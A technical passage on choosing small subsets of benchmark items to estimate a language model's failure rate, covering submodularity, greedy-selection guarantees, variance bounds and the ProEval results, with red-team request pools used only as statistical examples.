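Maio and Alexanderian (2025), in *On submodularity of the expected information gain*, give a short proof that this function is monotone and submodular. Adding an item with features x and noise variance σ² increases it by ½ log(1 + α), where

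α = xᵀ(R⁻¹ + J)⁻¹x / σ²

is the current variance of the item's prediction divided by its noise variance. That ratio can't be negative, so neither can the gain. Running some other item w first changes α to α − β²/(1 + α_w), where α_w is the same ratio for w, and β is the covariance of the two predictions divided by both noise standard deviations. The subtracted term can't be negative either, so running w never makes the first item more valuable.

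The effect is large for near-duplicates. If two items have identical features and α = 99, so that the noise is about 1 per cent of the prediction's variance, running one of them gains 3.32 bits. The value of α for the other then drops to 0.99 and its gain to 0.50 bits, so greedy selection will pick almost any unrelated item first. The proof requires independent noise, because each item must add a separate term to J. With correlated noise, an item's gain can grow as the set grows.

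Facility location also qualifies, and it needs no matrix inverse. Its name comes from the problem of opening a few warehouses so that every customer has a good one nearby. For test items, let sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 measure how well item i stands in for item j, for instance by the correlation of their scores across reference models, with negative values set to zero. The objective credits every item in the pool with its best proxy among those chosen:

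f(S) = Σ (largest sᵢⱼ over the items i in S), summed over all items j in the pool

Adding an item raises the credit of item j only if the new item is a better proxy for j than any already chosen. The best proxy for j never gets worse as the set grows, so the gain from adding a given item never increases.

Alexanderian's note has a small example with four customers and five possible facilities. Read the rows as four pool items that the evaluator wants to predict, and the columns as five candidate items to run:

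| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Row 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Row 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Row 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Gain as first pick | 1.45 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Gain after column 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – | 0.55 |

Greedy selection takes column 4 first, which gives a value of 2.30. Column 5 has a value of 1.90 on its own, but now it improves only row 4, from 0.20 to 0.75. That is still the largest gain available, so greedy selection adds column 5 and reaches 2.85. This happens to be the best of all ten pairs, just ahead of columns 3 and 4 at 2.80.

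An evaluator can get a guarantee for this particular answer without checking the other pairs. By the third line of the proof, the best pair's value is at most the greedy pair's 2.85 plus the two largest remaining gains. Once columns 4 and 5 are chosen, columns 1 and 2 would each add 0.15 and column 3 would add nothing. No pair can therefore exceed 3.15, so the greedy pair has at least 90 per cent of the best value. This check requires computing one more round of gains, and in practice it is often much more informative than the 63 per cent guarantee.

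The similarities can also come from the items' text. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Nian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computes them from numerical representations of each question, to choose a small set of questions for scoring candidate prompts as a language model proposes better ones. One variant gives more weight to covering questions on which the tested model is unsure, and it remains submodular because the weights are never negative. Another adds up the model's uncertainty over the chosen questions. Each question's gain then doesn't depend on what else is in the set, so greedy selection just sorts the questions by uncertainty and finds the exact optimum, but it may choose many near-duplicates.

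### Computing fewer gains

Choosing 100 items from 10,000 with the plain algorithm requires computing 995,050 gains. Each gain is calculated from a table of past results or item features, without running the target model. For facility location, each gain takes 10,000 comparisons, or about ten billion in all, which one ordinary computer can handle easily. Two shortcuts help when the objective is slower to compute.

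Lazy greedy selection keeps a list of items sorted by the gains it last computed. Since gains never grow, an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. At each step the algorithm first recomputes the gain of the top item. If the item stays at the top, the algorithm adds it without recomputing the others. Otherwise it moves the item down the list and repeats the check with the new top item. Apart from ties, this selects the same set as ordinary greedy selection, so the same guarantee holds. It saves no computation in the example with five columns, because every old gain is larger than the best new one and the algorithm has to recompute them all. Alexanderian reports that the saving is often massive on larger problems.

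Stochastic greedy selection computes gains only for a fresh random sample of the remaining items at each step. With samples of (N/k) ln(1/ε) items, rounded up, the selected set has an expected value of at least (1 − 1/e − ε) times the best possible. A sample of this size has only about an ε chance of missing all k items of the best set. In the same pool of 10,000, setting ε to 0.01 means sampling 461 items at each of the 100 steps, or 46,100 gains in total, about a twentieth of the original number. The guarantee falls from 63 to 62 per cent and now applies to the average over random samples, so a single run may do worse. The total number of gains computed is about N ln(1/ε) whatever the value of k, so the saving is greatest when k is large.

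### When items have different prices

An agent task may cost hundreds of times as much as a multiple-choice question, so it often makes more sense to budget in dollars than in items. Plain greedy selection ignores price, so it may spend nearly the whole budget on one early item. The obvious fix is cost-effective greedy selection, which adds the affordable item with the largest gain per dollar.

Choosing items by value per dollar can fail badly on its own. Suppose the budget is $100. A question costs $1 and has a value of 2, while an agent task costs $100 and has a value of 100. The question has more value per dollar, so the algorithm selects it first, and the remaining $99 is too little for the task. The algorithm ends with a value of 2 when 100 was available. Leskovec uses an example of this form in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks*, where the algorithm's share of the best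 value can be arbitrarily small.

The remedy is to compare the cost-effective greedy set with the best single item that fits the budget, and keep whichever has the higher value. The better of the two achieves at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32 per cent, of the highest value possible within the budget. Krause and Guestrin showed in 2005 that guarantees of this kind, already known for coverage problems, extend to submodular functions in general.

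The factor of one half arises because an item may not fit in the remaining budget. Let v be the first member of the best affordable set that the algorithm selected but could not add without exceeding the budget. The earlier proof, with gains per dollar in place of gains, shows that the greedy set together with v would reach 1 − 1/e of the best value. By submodularity, that combined value is at most the value of the greedy set plus the value of v alone, so one of the two must provide at least half of it.

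Nutov and Shoham (2020), in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, proved guarantees higher than 32 per cent: about 43 per cent without trying different starting items, 57 per cent by trying every possible first item, and the full 63 per cent by trying every possible starting pair. A pool of 10,000 items has about 50 million pairs, so few evaluators would try them all.

### A share of the objective, not of the precision

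These percentages all refer to f, and a high value of f may overstate how well the chosen items predict the rest. In facility location, each chosen item is its own perfect proxy and adds 1 to f. Suppose an evaluator chooses 100 items from a pool of 300, and the best set of that size has a value of 200. Greedy selection is then guaranteed a value of at least 126, but 100 of that comes from the chosen items themselves. That leaves a guarantee of only 26 for the 200 unchosen items, compared with 100 for the best set.

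A good value of f may not help with the evaluator's real goal either. Nian and colleagues compared their methods on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. The 63 per cent guarantee holds for unweighted facility location, but prompts tuned on questions chosen that way averaged 64.6 per cent correct, against 66.0 per cent for randomly chosen questions. The best average, 67.6 per cent, came from sorting questions by the model's stated confidence. However, choosing questions for tuning prompts differs from choosing them to estimate a failure rate.

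For information gain, the trouble is the logarithm. With a single unknown parameter, the gain is half the logarithm of the factor by which the variance shrinks. If the best set divides the variance by r, a set with 63.2 per cent of its information gain divides the variance by only r^0.632. Suppose the failure rate is the only unknown, with a prior standard deviation of 20 percentage points:

| Best set divides the variance by | A set with 63.2% of the gain divides it by | Ratio of the two variances | Standard error, best set | Standard error, other set |
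|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 6.3 points | 9.7 points |
| 100 | 18.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 338 | 29.6 | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |

The ratio has no upper limit. As the best set becomes more precise, another set can fall further behind it in precision and still meet the guarantee.

With several parameters, a set of items can provide most of the achievable information gain yet barely reduce uncertainty about the overall failure rate. For example, a pool might be 90 per cent type 1 and 10 per cent type 2, with a prior variance of 1 for each type's failure rate and a noise variance of 1 for type-1 items and 1/99 for type-2 items. The information gain from n₁ type-1 items and n₂ type-2 items is then ½ log[(1 + n₁)(1 + 99n₂)]. For ten items, this is largest with five of each. Ten type-2 items achieve 86 per cent of that gain, well above the guaranteed 63 per cent,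 but reduce the variance of the overall failure rate only from 0.820 to 0.810, whereas the even split reduces it to 0.135. Greedy selection does find the even split here, but the guarantee alone would not have ruled out choosing ten type-2 items.

An evaluator could avoid the conversion by greedily selecting items to reduce the failure rate's variance directly, but this reduction is not submodular in general.

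## What greedy selection guarantees for variance

The 63 per cent guarantee doesn't cover greedy selection that directly minimises the failure rate's variance, because an item can reduce that variance more when it is added to a larger set.

### When one item makes another more useful

Suppose half the items in a red-team pool are harmful requests, which a model fails by complying, and the other half are harmless requests that look suspicious, which a model fails by refusing. A cautious model does well on the first half and badly on the second, and a permissive model does the reverse. Let θ₁ be the target model's overall failure rate and θ₂ its caution. The target fails each harmful request with probability θ₁ − θ₂ and each harmless one with probability θ₁ + θ₂. Averaging over the pool cancels θ₂, so c = (1, 0).

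Under the evaluator's prior, θ₁ has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, and θ₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.08. Each item's latent variance, the prior variance of its failure probability, is then 0.09. A pass-or-fail score with an even chance of failure has a total variance of 0.25, so the noise variance is 0.16.

One item of either kind removes 0.01²/0.25 = 0.0004 from the variance of θ₁. If the evaluator runs one of each kind, caution cancels out of the average of the two scores, which has a variance of 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09. The pair removes 0.01²/0.09 = 0.0011, so the second item removes 0.0007, nearly twice what it would have removed alone.

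This example depends on negative correlation between the two kinds, but variance reduction can fail to be submodular without it. *An Improved Greedy Algorithm for Subset Selection in Linear Estimation* (Dutta, Wilde and Smith, 2022) gives an example with points on a line, where nearby points have similar values and every correlation is positive. The aim is to estimate the value at 0 from noisy measurements elsewhere. After a measurement at 0.6784, adding one at 0.6892 reduces the variance by 0.1021. After measurements at both 0.6784 and 1.4869, adding the one at 0.6892 reduces it by slightly over 0.1025, a tiny increase that submodularity does not allow.

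Statisticians call the variable responsible a suppressor, which *Two-Sided Weak Submodularity for Matroid Constrained Optimization and Regression* (2021) defines as a variable whose observation increases the correlation between some other variable and the target quantity. In the red-team pool, running a harmful request raises the correlation between a harmless request's score and the overall failure rate from 0.20 to 0.27. According to *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011), the variance removed is submodular exactly when no observation can increase a correlation in this way, whatever the evaluator has already observed.

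Some priors rule out suppressors. Ma and colleagues prove that variance reduction is submodular in their graph model, where a link between two items can only make their scores more alike. Greedy selection therefore keeps the 63 per cent guarantee. A pool that tests for both compliance and refusal doesn't fit such a model.

### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how far a function is from submodular. Take any set L of items already chosen and any group S of up to k further items. Add up the gains from adding each member of S to L separately, and divide by the gain from adding them all together. The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value this fraction can take:

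γ = min over L and S of [Σ Δ(i, L), over the items i in S] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)]

For a submodular function, the separate gains always add up to at least the joint gain, so the fraction is at least 1 and γ is set to 1 by convention. In the red-team pool, the separate gains from one item of each kind total 0.0008 and the joint gain is 0.0011, so γ is at most 0.72.

Das and Kempe study how to choose the k variables that best predict another variable by linear regression. They seek to maximise R², the share of the predicted variable's variance that the chosen variables explain. If the predicted variable is the failure rate and the others are item scores, maximising R² is c-optimality with a prior. They prove that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best possible R².

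The proof differs from the one for 63 per cent in one step. The separate gains of the best set's items may add up to only γ times the remaining gap, so each greedy step is guaranteed to close only γ/k of that gap, instead of 1/k.

Computing γ exactly would mean checking every pair of sets. Das and Kempe show that it is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the scores, and independent noise keeps that eigenvalue above zero. Let hᵢ = xᵢᵀRxᵢ/σᵢ² be item i's latent variance divided by its noise variance before any run, and let h be the largest hᵢ in the pool. Noise makes up 1/(1 + hᵢ) of the variance of item i's score, and no eigenvalue of the correlation matrix can be smaller than the smallest of these shares. Hence

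γ ≥ 1/(1 + h)

Das and Kempe don't state the bound in this form, but it follows directly from theirs. In the red-team pool h = 0.09/0.16 ≈ 0.56, so γ is at least 0.64 and greedy selection removes at least 47 per cent of the variance that the best set would remove. It actually does much better, because it alternates between harmful and harmless requests, which is the best choice at every budget.

An evaluator who chose the items most correlated with the failure rate, ignoring the correlations between items, could do far worse. Every item in this pool has the same correlation with θ₁, so an evaluator with a budget of 100 items could break the ties badly and choose only harmful requests. That set removes only 13 per cent as much variance as 50 items of each kind.

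The ratio also gives a guarantee when the evaluator fixes the precision and wants to run as few items as possible. Das and Kempe (2018), in *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications*, show that if γ is bounded away from zero, greedy selection needs at most roughly log N times the minimum number of items. This guarantee is weak, since the natural logarithm is about 9 for a pool of 10,000 items.

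### Curvature

The submodularity ratio limits how much gains can grow. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, combine it with curvature, which measures how much gains can shrink. The curvature α is the smallest number for which an item always keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its gain as other items join the set. It is 0 if gains never shrink and 1 if an item can lose all its value. Greedy selection then achieves at least

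(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ))

of the best value. With γ = 0.64, this is 47 per cent for α = 1, 55 per cent for α = 0.5 and 64 per cent as α approaches 0. Bian and colleagues construct functions for every combination of α and γ on which greedy selection does no better than their guarantee.

Accounting for curvature seldom improves the guarantee much for a benchmark, because near-duplicate items push the curvature α close to 1, and at α = 1 the formula reduces to Das and Kempe's.

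### Guarantees for A-, V- and E-optimality

Bian and colleagues also derive a lower bound on γ for A-optimality with a prior. The bound shrinks as the pool grows, because it depends on the largest singular value of the whole table of features. Mussmann computed the bound for 1,000 random items and 20 parameters, and it guaranteed only 0.026 per cent of the best reduction in variance.

The single-target case gives a better bound on γ. A- and V-optimality both sum variances, and the inequality with 1/(1 + h) holds for each variance, so it holds for the sum. In Mussmann's simulation h is 1, so γ is at least one half and greedy selection achieves at least 39 per cent of the best possible reduction, whatever the size of the pool.

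Bian and colleagues tested greedy A-optimal selection on 14 records from a Boston housing data set, few enough to search every subset, and the greedy designs came close to the best. They could not compute γ in full, but a version that considers only the sets greedy selection passes through was close to 1.

Chamon and Ribeiro instead compare an item's gain when added to a small set with its gain when added to a larger set that contains the small one. For A-optimality with equal, independent prior variances, they show that the first gain is at least 1/(1 + 2kh) times the second. Greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − e^(−1/(1 + 2kh)) of the best reduction. As the items get noisier, h approaches zero and the guarantee approaches 63 per cent. For h = 0.56 and a budget of k = 100, the guarantee is below 1 per cent.

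Their theorem can give a stronger guarantee than the simple formula does. In one numerical case, where each measurement's signal was a tenth as strong as its noise, a more exact version of the bound ensured that about 55 greedily chosen measurements had at least 63 per cent of the value of the best 40.

This type of guarantee is impossible for c-optimality in general. Suppose the red-team pool also contained items whose scores depended only on caution. Running such an item first would remove no variance from θ₁, but running it after a harmful request would remove some, so the ratio of the earlier gain to the later one is zero. The submodularity ratio stays positive because it compares a group's joint gain with the sum of its members' individual gains, which includes the harmful request's own gain.

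E-optimality has only a guarantee with an additive loss. Chamon and Ribeiro show that greedy selection reduces the largest eigenvalue by at least 63 per cent of

(best possible reduction) − (loss)

where the loss may be as large as 2k²h times the prior variance of a parameter. The best possible reduction can't exceed that prior variance, so the guarantee has no content unless 2k²h is below 1. With 100 items, h would have to be below 0.00005. The trouble may lie in the proof, since greedy E-optimal designs compared well with other methods in their simulations.

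Chamon and Ribeiro also tested greedy A-optimal design on a problem much like choosing benchmark items. A film service predicts a new viewer's ratings by asking about a few films and using the past ratings of 9,000 other viewers. Those viewers correspond to reference models, and the 1,620 films correspond to items. With ten films chosen greedily, the average error was 2.3 rating points. With films chosen at random, it stayed between 2.8 and 3.3 points, even when the service asked about as many as 50. The test measured errors in predicting individual ratings, whereas errors can cancel in a pool average.

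### Variance removed and variance left

All the guarantees so far concern the variance that greedy selection removes, but an evaluator cares about the variance that remains. Greedy selection can achieve a good share of the possible reduction and still leave far too much variance.

Suppose the failure rate has a prior standard deviation of 20 percentage points, or a variance of 0.04. The best set of items reduces the standard deviation to 1 point, which removes 0.0399 of the variance. A set that removes 63 per cent as much leaves a variance of 0.0148, or a standard deviation of 12 points. Even a set that removes 99 per cent as much leaves a standard deviation of 2.2 points, more than twice that of the best set.

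The problem gets worse as the prior gets vaguer. A wide prior includes a lot of variance that almost any sensible set would remove, and the guarantee counts all of that reduction. In Mussmann's simulation, the limit that Chamon and Ribeiro's guarantee places on the remaining variance became useless after about ten items. The limit from Bian and colleagues was useless from the first item, because it implied only that the best item would leave a total variance of at least −1,908, and variance cannot be negative.

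### A bound on what remains

Mussmann (July 2026) solves this problem for A- and V-optimality by analysing the reciprocal of the remaining variance. Greedy selection picks the same items whether it minimises the variance or maximises its reciprocal. A guarantee of at least a fixed share of the best reciprocal also limits the variance to a fixed multiple of the best variance.

The reciprocal isn't submodular either, but Mussmann proves that its submodularity ratio is at least 1/(1 + h). Das and Kempe's theorem then gives

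(variance left by greedy selection) / (variance left by the best set) ≤ 1 / (1 − e^(−1/(1 + h))) ≤ h + 1.582

Here h is again the largest ratio of latent to noise variance, which Mussmann calls the maximum initial leverage score. The constant 1.582 is 1/(1 − 1/e). The bound doesn't depend on the size of the pool, the number of parameters or the budget.

Mussmann shows that the dependence on h is unavoidable, using a pool of eight items, four parameters and a budget of four. Four of the items each measure a single parameter, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. The other four each measure a different combination of all four parameters, with a ratio of h. Running all four combination items separates the parameters and leaves 1/(1 + h) of each prior variance, while running the four single-parameter items leaves one fifth.

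Greedy selection picks the plain items, because a single mixed item can't separate the parameters. The best plain item removes 0.80 of total variance at the first step, while a mixed item removes less than 0.72 however precise it is. With every later choice the comparison comes out the same way. Greedy selection therefore leaves (1 + h)/5 times as much variance as the mixed items do:

| h | Ratio of remaining variances | Ratio of standard errors | Upper bound on the ratio of variances |
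|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11/5 = 2.2 | 1.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 101/5 = 20.2 | 4.5 | 101.6 |
| 1,000 | 1001/5 = 200.2 | 14.1 | 1,001.6 |

The upper bound is thus within a factor of about five of the worst that can happen.

### Extending the bound to the failure rate

Mussmann's theorem applies to minimising a trace, and its version for V-optimality requires a weight matrix of full rank. Estimating a single failure rate gives the weight matrix ccᵀ, which has rank one, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover c-optimality. The proof still works if cᵀ(·)c replaces the trace, but this extension is not in Mussmann's paper, so each step needs checking.

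Let zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ. Let L be the items already chosen and S any group of further items, with M = R⁻¹ + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ over L and B = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ over S. The variance of the failure rate after running L is v(L) = cᵀM⁻¹c, and g(L) = 1/v(L).

1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (aᵀb)² ≤ (aᵀa)(bᵀb) for any vectors a and b. Take a = (M + B)^(−½)c and b = (M + B)^(½)M⁻¹c. Then aᵀb = v(L), and the inequality becomes

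   v(L)² ≤ v(L ∪ S) × [v(L) + Σ (cᵀM⁻¹zᵢ)²], summed over S

2. Dividing by v(L)² v(L ∪ S) and rearranging gives a ceiling on the joint gain:

   g(L ∪ S) − g(L) ≤ Σ (cᵀM⁻¹zᵢ)² / v(L)²

3. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a matrix inverse after the addition of one item, gives the reduction from item i alone:

   v(L) − v(L ∪ {i}) = (cᵀM⁻¹zᵢ)² / (1 + zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ)

   The denominator is at most 1 + h, because running other items never increases the variance of item i's prediction.

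4. The gain in the reciprocal from item i is the reduction in step 3 divided by v(L) v(L ∪ {i}). Since v(L ∪ {i}) is no larger than v(L), this gain is at least (cᵀM⁻¹zᵢ)² / [(1 + h) v(L)²].

5. Adding up step 4 over S and comparing the total with step 2 shows that the separate gains come to at least 1/(1 + h) of the joint gain.

The submodularity ratio of g is therefore at least 1/(1 + h), and the bound of h + 1.582 holds for the variance of the failure rate. (The starting value g(∅) is above zero, but this only helps greedy selection, because both sets begin with it.)

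In the red-team pool, a latent variance of 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.16 give h ≈ 0.56, so greedy selection leaves at most about 2.1 times the smallest possible variance. Its standard error is then at most about 1.46 times the best possible. If the best 100 items would give a standard error of 3 points, 100 greedily chosen items will give one below 4.4 points. With 200 greedily chosen items, the variance is at most 1.4 times what the best 100 would leave.

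A factor of 2.1 limits how poorly greedy selection can do, but it doesn't establish that greedy selection beats random sampling. In the earlier example with two types of item, the plain average of a random sample had only 1.3 times the variance of the best design. An evaluator can check which method has the lower variance for a given pool by computing both variances under the model, without running any items.

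### How the bound fails as noise disappears

The more of a score's variance the statistical model attributes to its parameters, the less it counts as noise and the weaker the bound becomes:

| Latent share of score variance | h | Largest ratio of remaining variances | Largest ratio of standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.56 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99 | 100.5 | 10.0 |

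The bound grows without limit as the noise goes to zero, which matters for language models that give the same answer on every run. If a handful of features describes the items, the differences between such a deterministic target's scores and what the features predict still act as noise. The bound holds if those differences are independent across items. But if the statistical model has a separate unknown for every item, the only noise is variation between runs. A deterministic target has none, so h is infinite. Because h is a maximum, a single item with almost no noise makes the bound too large to be useful for the whole pool.

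Chamon and Ribeiro argue that when measurements are precise, most designs do about equally well unless the measurements are highly correlated, so a poor choice does little harm. That reasoning is more reliable for estimating the whole set of parameters than for estimating one weighted sum, as a variation on the red-team pool shows.

Variances here are in units of the prior variance of θ₁, and caution has a prior variance of 2. The harmful and harmless requests are now very precise, with a noise variance of 3/h. The pool also contains ambiguous requests, whose scores don't depend on caution but have a noise variance of 1. At the first step, an ambiguous request removes half the variance of θ₁, while a precise one removes less than a third because its score also depends on caution, which is unknown. However many ambiguous requests have been run, another one removes more variance than a precise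 one would, so greedy selection never picks a precise request while ambiguous ones remain.

With a budget of 100, greedy selection leaves 1/101 of the prior variance, while fifty precise requests of each kind leave 1/(1 + 100h/3) of it. Greedy selection's variance is 3.3 times as large for h = 10 and 33 times as large for h = 100. The growth with h is therefore a weakness of greedy selection itself for estimating a failure rate, and a better proof could not remove it.

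### Alternatives to greedy selection

Mussmann mentions convex relaxation and combinatorial methods as alternatives. All of them can come close to the best variance, given a large enough budget.

Convex relaxation rounds a fractional design to a subset. Because it chooses all items jointly, it would find the balanced set of precise requests at once. With 16 parameters, the rounding guarantee of Allen-Zhu and colleagues applies only from 720 items, with an approximation factor of 3.7. This guarantee needs no prior, whereas Mussmann's bound grows without limit as the prior gets vaguer.

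Volume sampling, which Nikolov and colleagues (2022) adapted to A-optimal design, replaces the rounding step with a random draw of k items. Each possible sample is drawn with probability proportional to the determinant of its information matrix times the sample's probability under k independent draws that use the fractional weights as probabilities. Samples that leave some parameter unmeasured have a determinant of zero, so they are never drawn.

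A short calculation gives the expected variance if repeats are allowed. Let M̄ be the weighted average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ/σᵢ². For a nonsingular matrix, J⁻¹ is the adjugate (the transposed matrix of cofactors) divided by the determinant. Multiplying by the determinant when sampling cancels the division, so the average of J⁻¹ over samples is the expected adjugate divided by the expected determinant under independent draws. These are k(k − 1)…(k − p + 2) adj(M̄) and k(k − 1)…(k − p + 1) det(M̄), and their ratio is

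average of J⁻¹ = M̄⁻¹ / (k − p + 1)

The fractional design has J⁻¹ = M̄⁻¹/k, and no subset can have a lower variance than the best fractional design. The expected variance is therefore at most k/(k − p + 1) times the lowest possible, under A-, V- and c-optimality. With 16 parameters, this factor is 2 for 30 items and 1.1 for 165. The formula is only a guide because it allows repeated items and a test needs distinct ones, though in a large pool several items with nearly identical features can serve as repeats.

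Local search starts with any set of k items and swaps a chosen item for an unchosen one whenever this improves the criterion. Madan and colleagues (2019) analysed it for optimal design. For D-optimality with repeats, if no single swap can improve a set, its p-th root of det(J⁻¹) is at most k/(k − p + 1) times the optimal value. Summing the no-improvement condition over the k chosen items shows that no item in the pool can have xᵀJ⁻¹x/σ² above p/(k − p + 1). The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives the factor.

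For the failure rate, local search can get stuck where greedy selection does. In the pool with ambiguous requests, replacing one ambiguous request with one precise request increases the variance, because a single precise request doesn't cancel the effect of caution. A search that swapped in two precise requests at once, one harmful and one harmless, would escape.

| Method | Guaranteed multiple of the best variance, with 16 parameters | Budget | Conditions |
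|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 2.1 | Any | Prior and noise with h ≈ 0.56 |
| Relaxation with rounding | 3.7 | 720 | None on the prior |
| | 1.8 | 8,000 | |
| Volume sampling | 2.0 on average | 30 | Repeats allowed |
| | 1.1 on average | 165 | |
| Local search | 2.0 for the p-th root of the determinant | 30 | D-optimality, repeats allowed |
| | 1.1 for the p-th root of the determinant | 165 | |

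Speed has been the main argument for greedy selection. Bian and colleagues compared it with a convex relaxation for A-optimality on 250 candidates with 120 features. Greedy selection took 11 seconds, the relaxation took 65 minutes, and the greedy designs were as good or better. *Randomized Greedy Sensor Selection* (Hashemi, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) used a form of stochastic greedy selection that was faster still, with essentially no loss of accuracy in simulations. Speed is a weaker argument when estimating a single failure rate, because linear programming quickly finds the best fractional c-optimal design when there is no prior.

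For any h, an evaluator can also compare the greedy set's variance with that of the best fractional design. In the pool with ambiguous requests and h = 100, the greedy set's variance would be 33 times that of the fractional design, so the evaluator would know to choose a different set before running any items.

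## Selecting items with a Gaussian model of past results

Greedy selection needs a prior covariance and a noise variance, both of which the examples so far have assumed. An evaluator with a table of reference models' scores can estimate the prior from it. One way is to treat each model's scores on the pool as a draw from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which has a mean for every item and a covariance for every pair of items. The target model is then another draw from the same distribution, and each score the evaluator observes changes the expected scores on the other items.

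This is a form of Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an integral or an average (here, the failure rate) from a few observed values and a prior for the rest.

### The procedure, with three items

1. For each item i, compute the mean failure score μᵢ across the reference models. For each pair of items, compute the covariance Σᵢⱼ.
2. Assume that the target's tendencies to fail the items are a draw from the Gaussian with these means and covariances, and that each observed score is the tendency plus independent noise of variance σ².
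3. For each item not yet run, compute aᵢ, the average of Σᵢⱼ over all items j in the pool. Running item i would reduce the variance of the failure rate by aᵢ² / (Σᵢᵢ + σ²).
4. Run the item with the largest reduction and record its score yᵢ.
5. Update every mean and covariance:

   new μⱼ = μⱼ + Σᵢⱼ(yᵢ − μᵢ) / (Σᵢᵢ + σ²)

   new Σⱼₗ = Σⱼₗ − ΣᵢⱼΣᵢₗ / (Σᵢᵢ + σ²)

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then report the average of the means.

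Step 3 is greedy selection for c-optimality with a prior, since aᵢ is the covariance between item i and the failure rate.

In this invented example, five reference models have run three items, and 1 marks a failure:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference model 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
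| Reference model 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Each item has a variance of 0.30. We divide by four instead of five, as is usual when the means come from the same data. The covariance is 0.20 between A and B, 0.05 between B and C, and −0.05 between A and C. The nine entries of the covariance matrix add up to 1.30, so the variance of the failure rate is 1.30/9, or 0.144.

Suppose σ² is 0.10, and the target turns out to fail B and pass C:

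| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before any run | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| Variance reduction if run first | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.025 | |
| Mean after a failure on B | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.475 | 0.742 |
| Variance reduction if run second | 0.011 | – | 0.015 | |
| Mean after a pass on C | 0.990 | 0.835 | 0.121 | 0.649 |

The evaluator runs B first because it covaries most with the average. Item A initially looks second best, but it is strongly correlated with B, so C is the better choice once B has run. The variance of the failure rate falls from 0.144 to 0.060 after B and to 0.045 after C.

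If the target had passed B, the estimate would have dropped to 0.283, but C would still have been the next pick, because the variances don't depend on the scores. An evaluator can therefore choose a batch in advance and run it in parallel, as Huang and colleagues point out.

### ProEval at a 1 per cent budget

Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this procedure in April 2026 as part of their ProEval system. They used 16 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 12B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and nine datasets:

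| Dataset | Task | Items |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 |
| SVAMP | School mathematics with varied wording | 700 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that take several steps | 1,603 |
| MMLU | Professional law questions | 1,534 |
| GQA | Questions about images | 2,000 |
| ToxicChat, Jigsaw, DICES | Judging whether text is toxic or unsafe | 1,500 each |
| DIVE | Judging whether generated images are unsafe | 1,500 |

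In the judging tasks, a failure is a disagreement with human raters. A budget of 1 per cent means running between 7 and 20 items.

Each model served in turn as the target, with other models as references. Two models cannot process images, which leaves 140 combinations of target and dataset. ProEval's published errors allow a comparison of three methods: the plain average of randomly drawn items, the Gaussian estimate from randomly drawn items, and the Gaussian estimate from greedily chosen items. These are the average absolute errors in percentage points:

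| Target models | Random items, plain average | Random items, Gaussian estimate | Chosen items, Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| All 16 models | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 |

Across all 16 models, the prior accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over the plain average, and the choice of items accounts for the other third. Zhang and colleagues' regression experiment likewise gained most from the reference models and little from the choice of items.

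Choosing items greedily gave a smaller error than drawing them at random in 95 of the 140 combinations, a larger error in 36 and the same error in 9. Some of the increases were large, from 4.0 to 8.8 points for GPT-4o on the law questions and from 0.9 to 4.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on StrategyQA. But single comparisons are noisy, because greedy selection always picks the same items and so gives only one error per combination, while the figures for random drawing are averages of five runs.

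Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer items than other methods to get within one percentage point of the true rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it often needed only one or two. An estimate from so few items comes almost entirely from the reference models, so this result mainly shows that their average rate was already close to the target model's. The count also stops when the error first falls to one point, and an evaluator can't detect that without knowing the true rate.

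### Covariances from text

When no reference models have run the items, ProEval can compute covariances from the text of the prompts. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, this was much less accurate, and choosing items greedily made it worse:

| Source of the covariances | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Text, with a representation tuned on past results | 5.6 | 7.3 |
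| Text, with an off-the-shelf representation | 9.2 | 10.6 |

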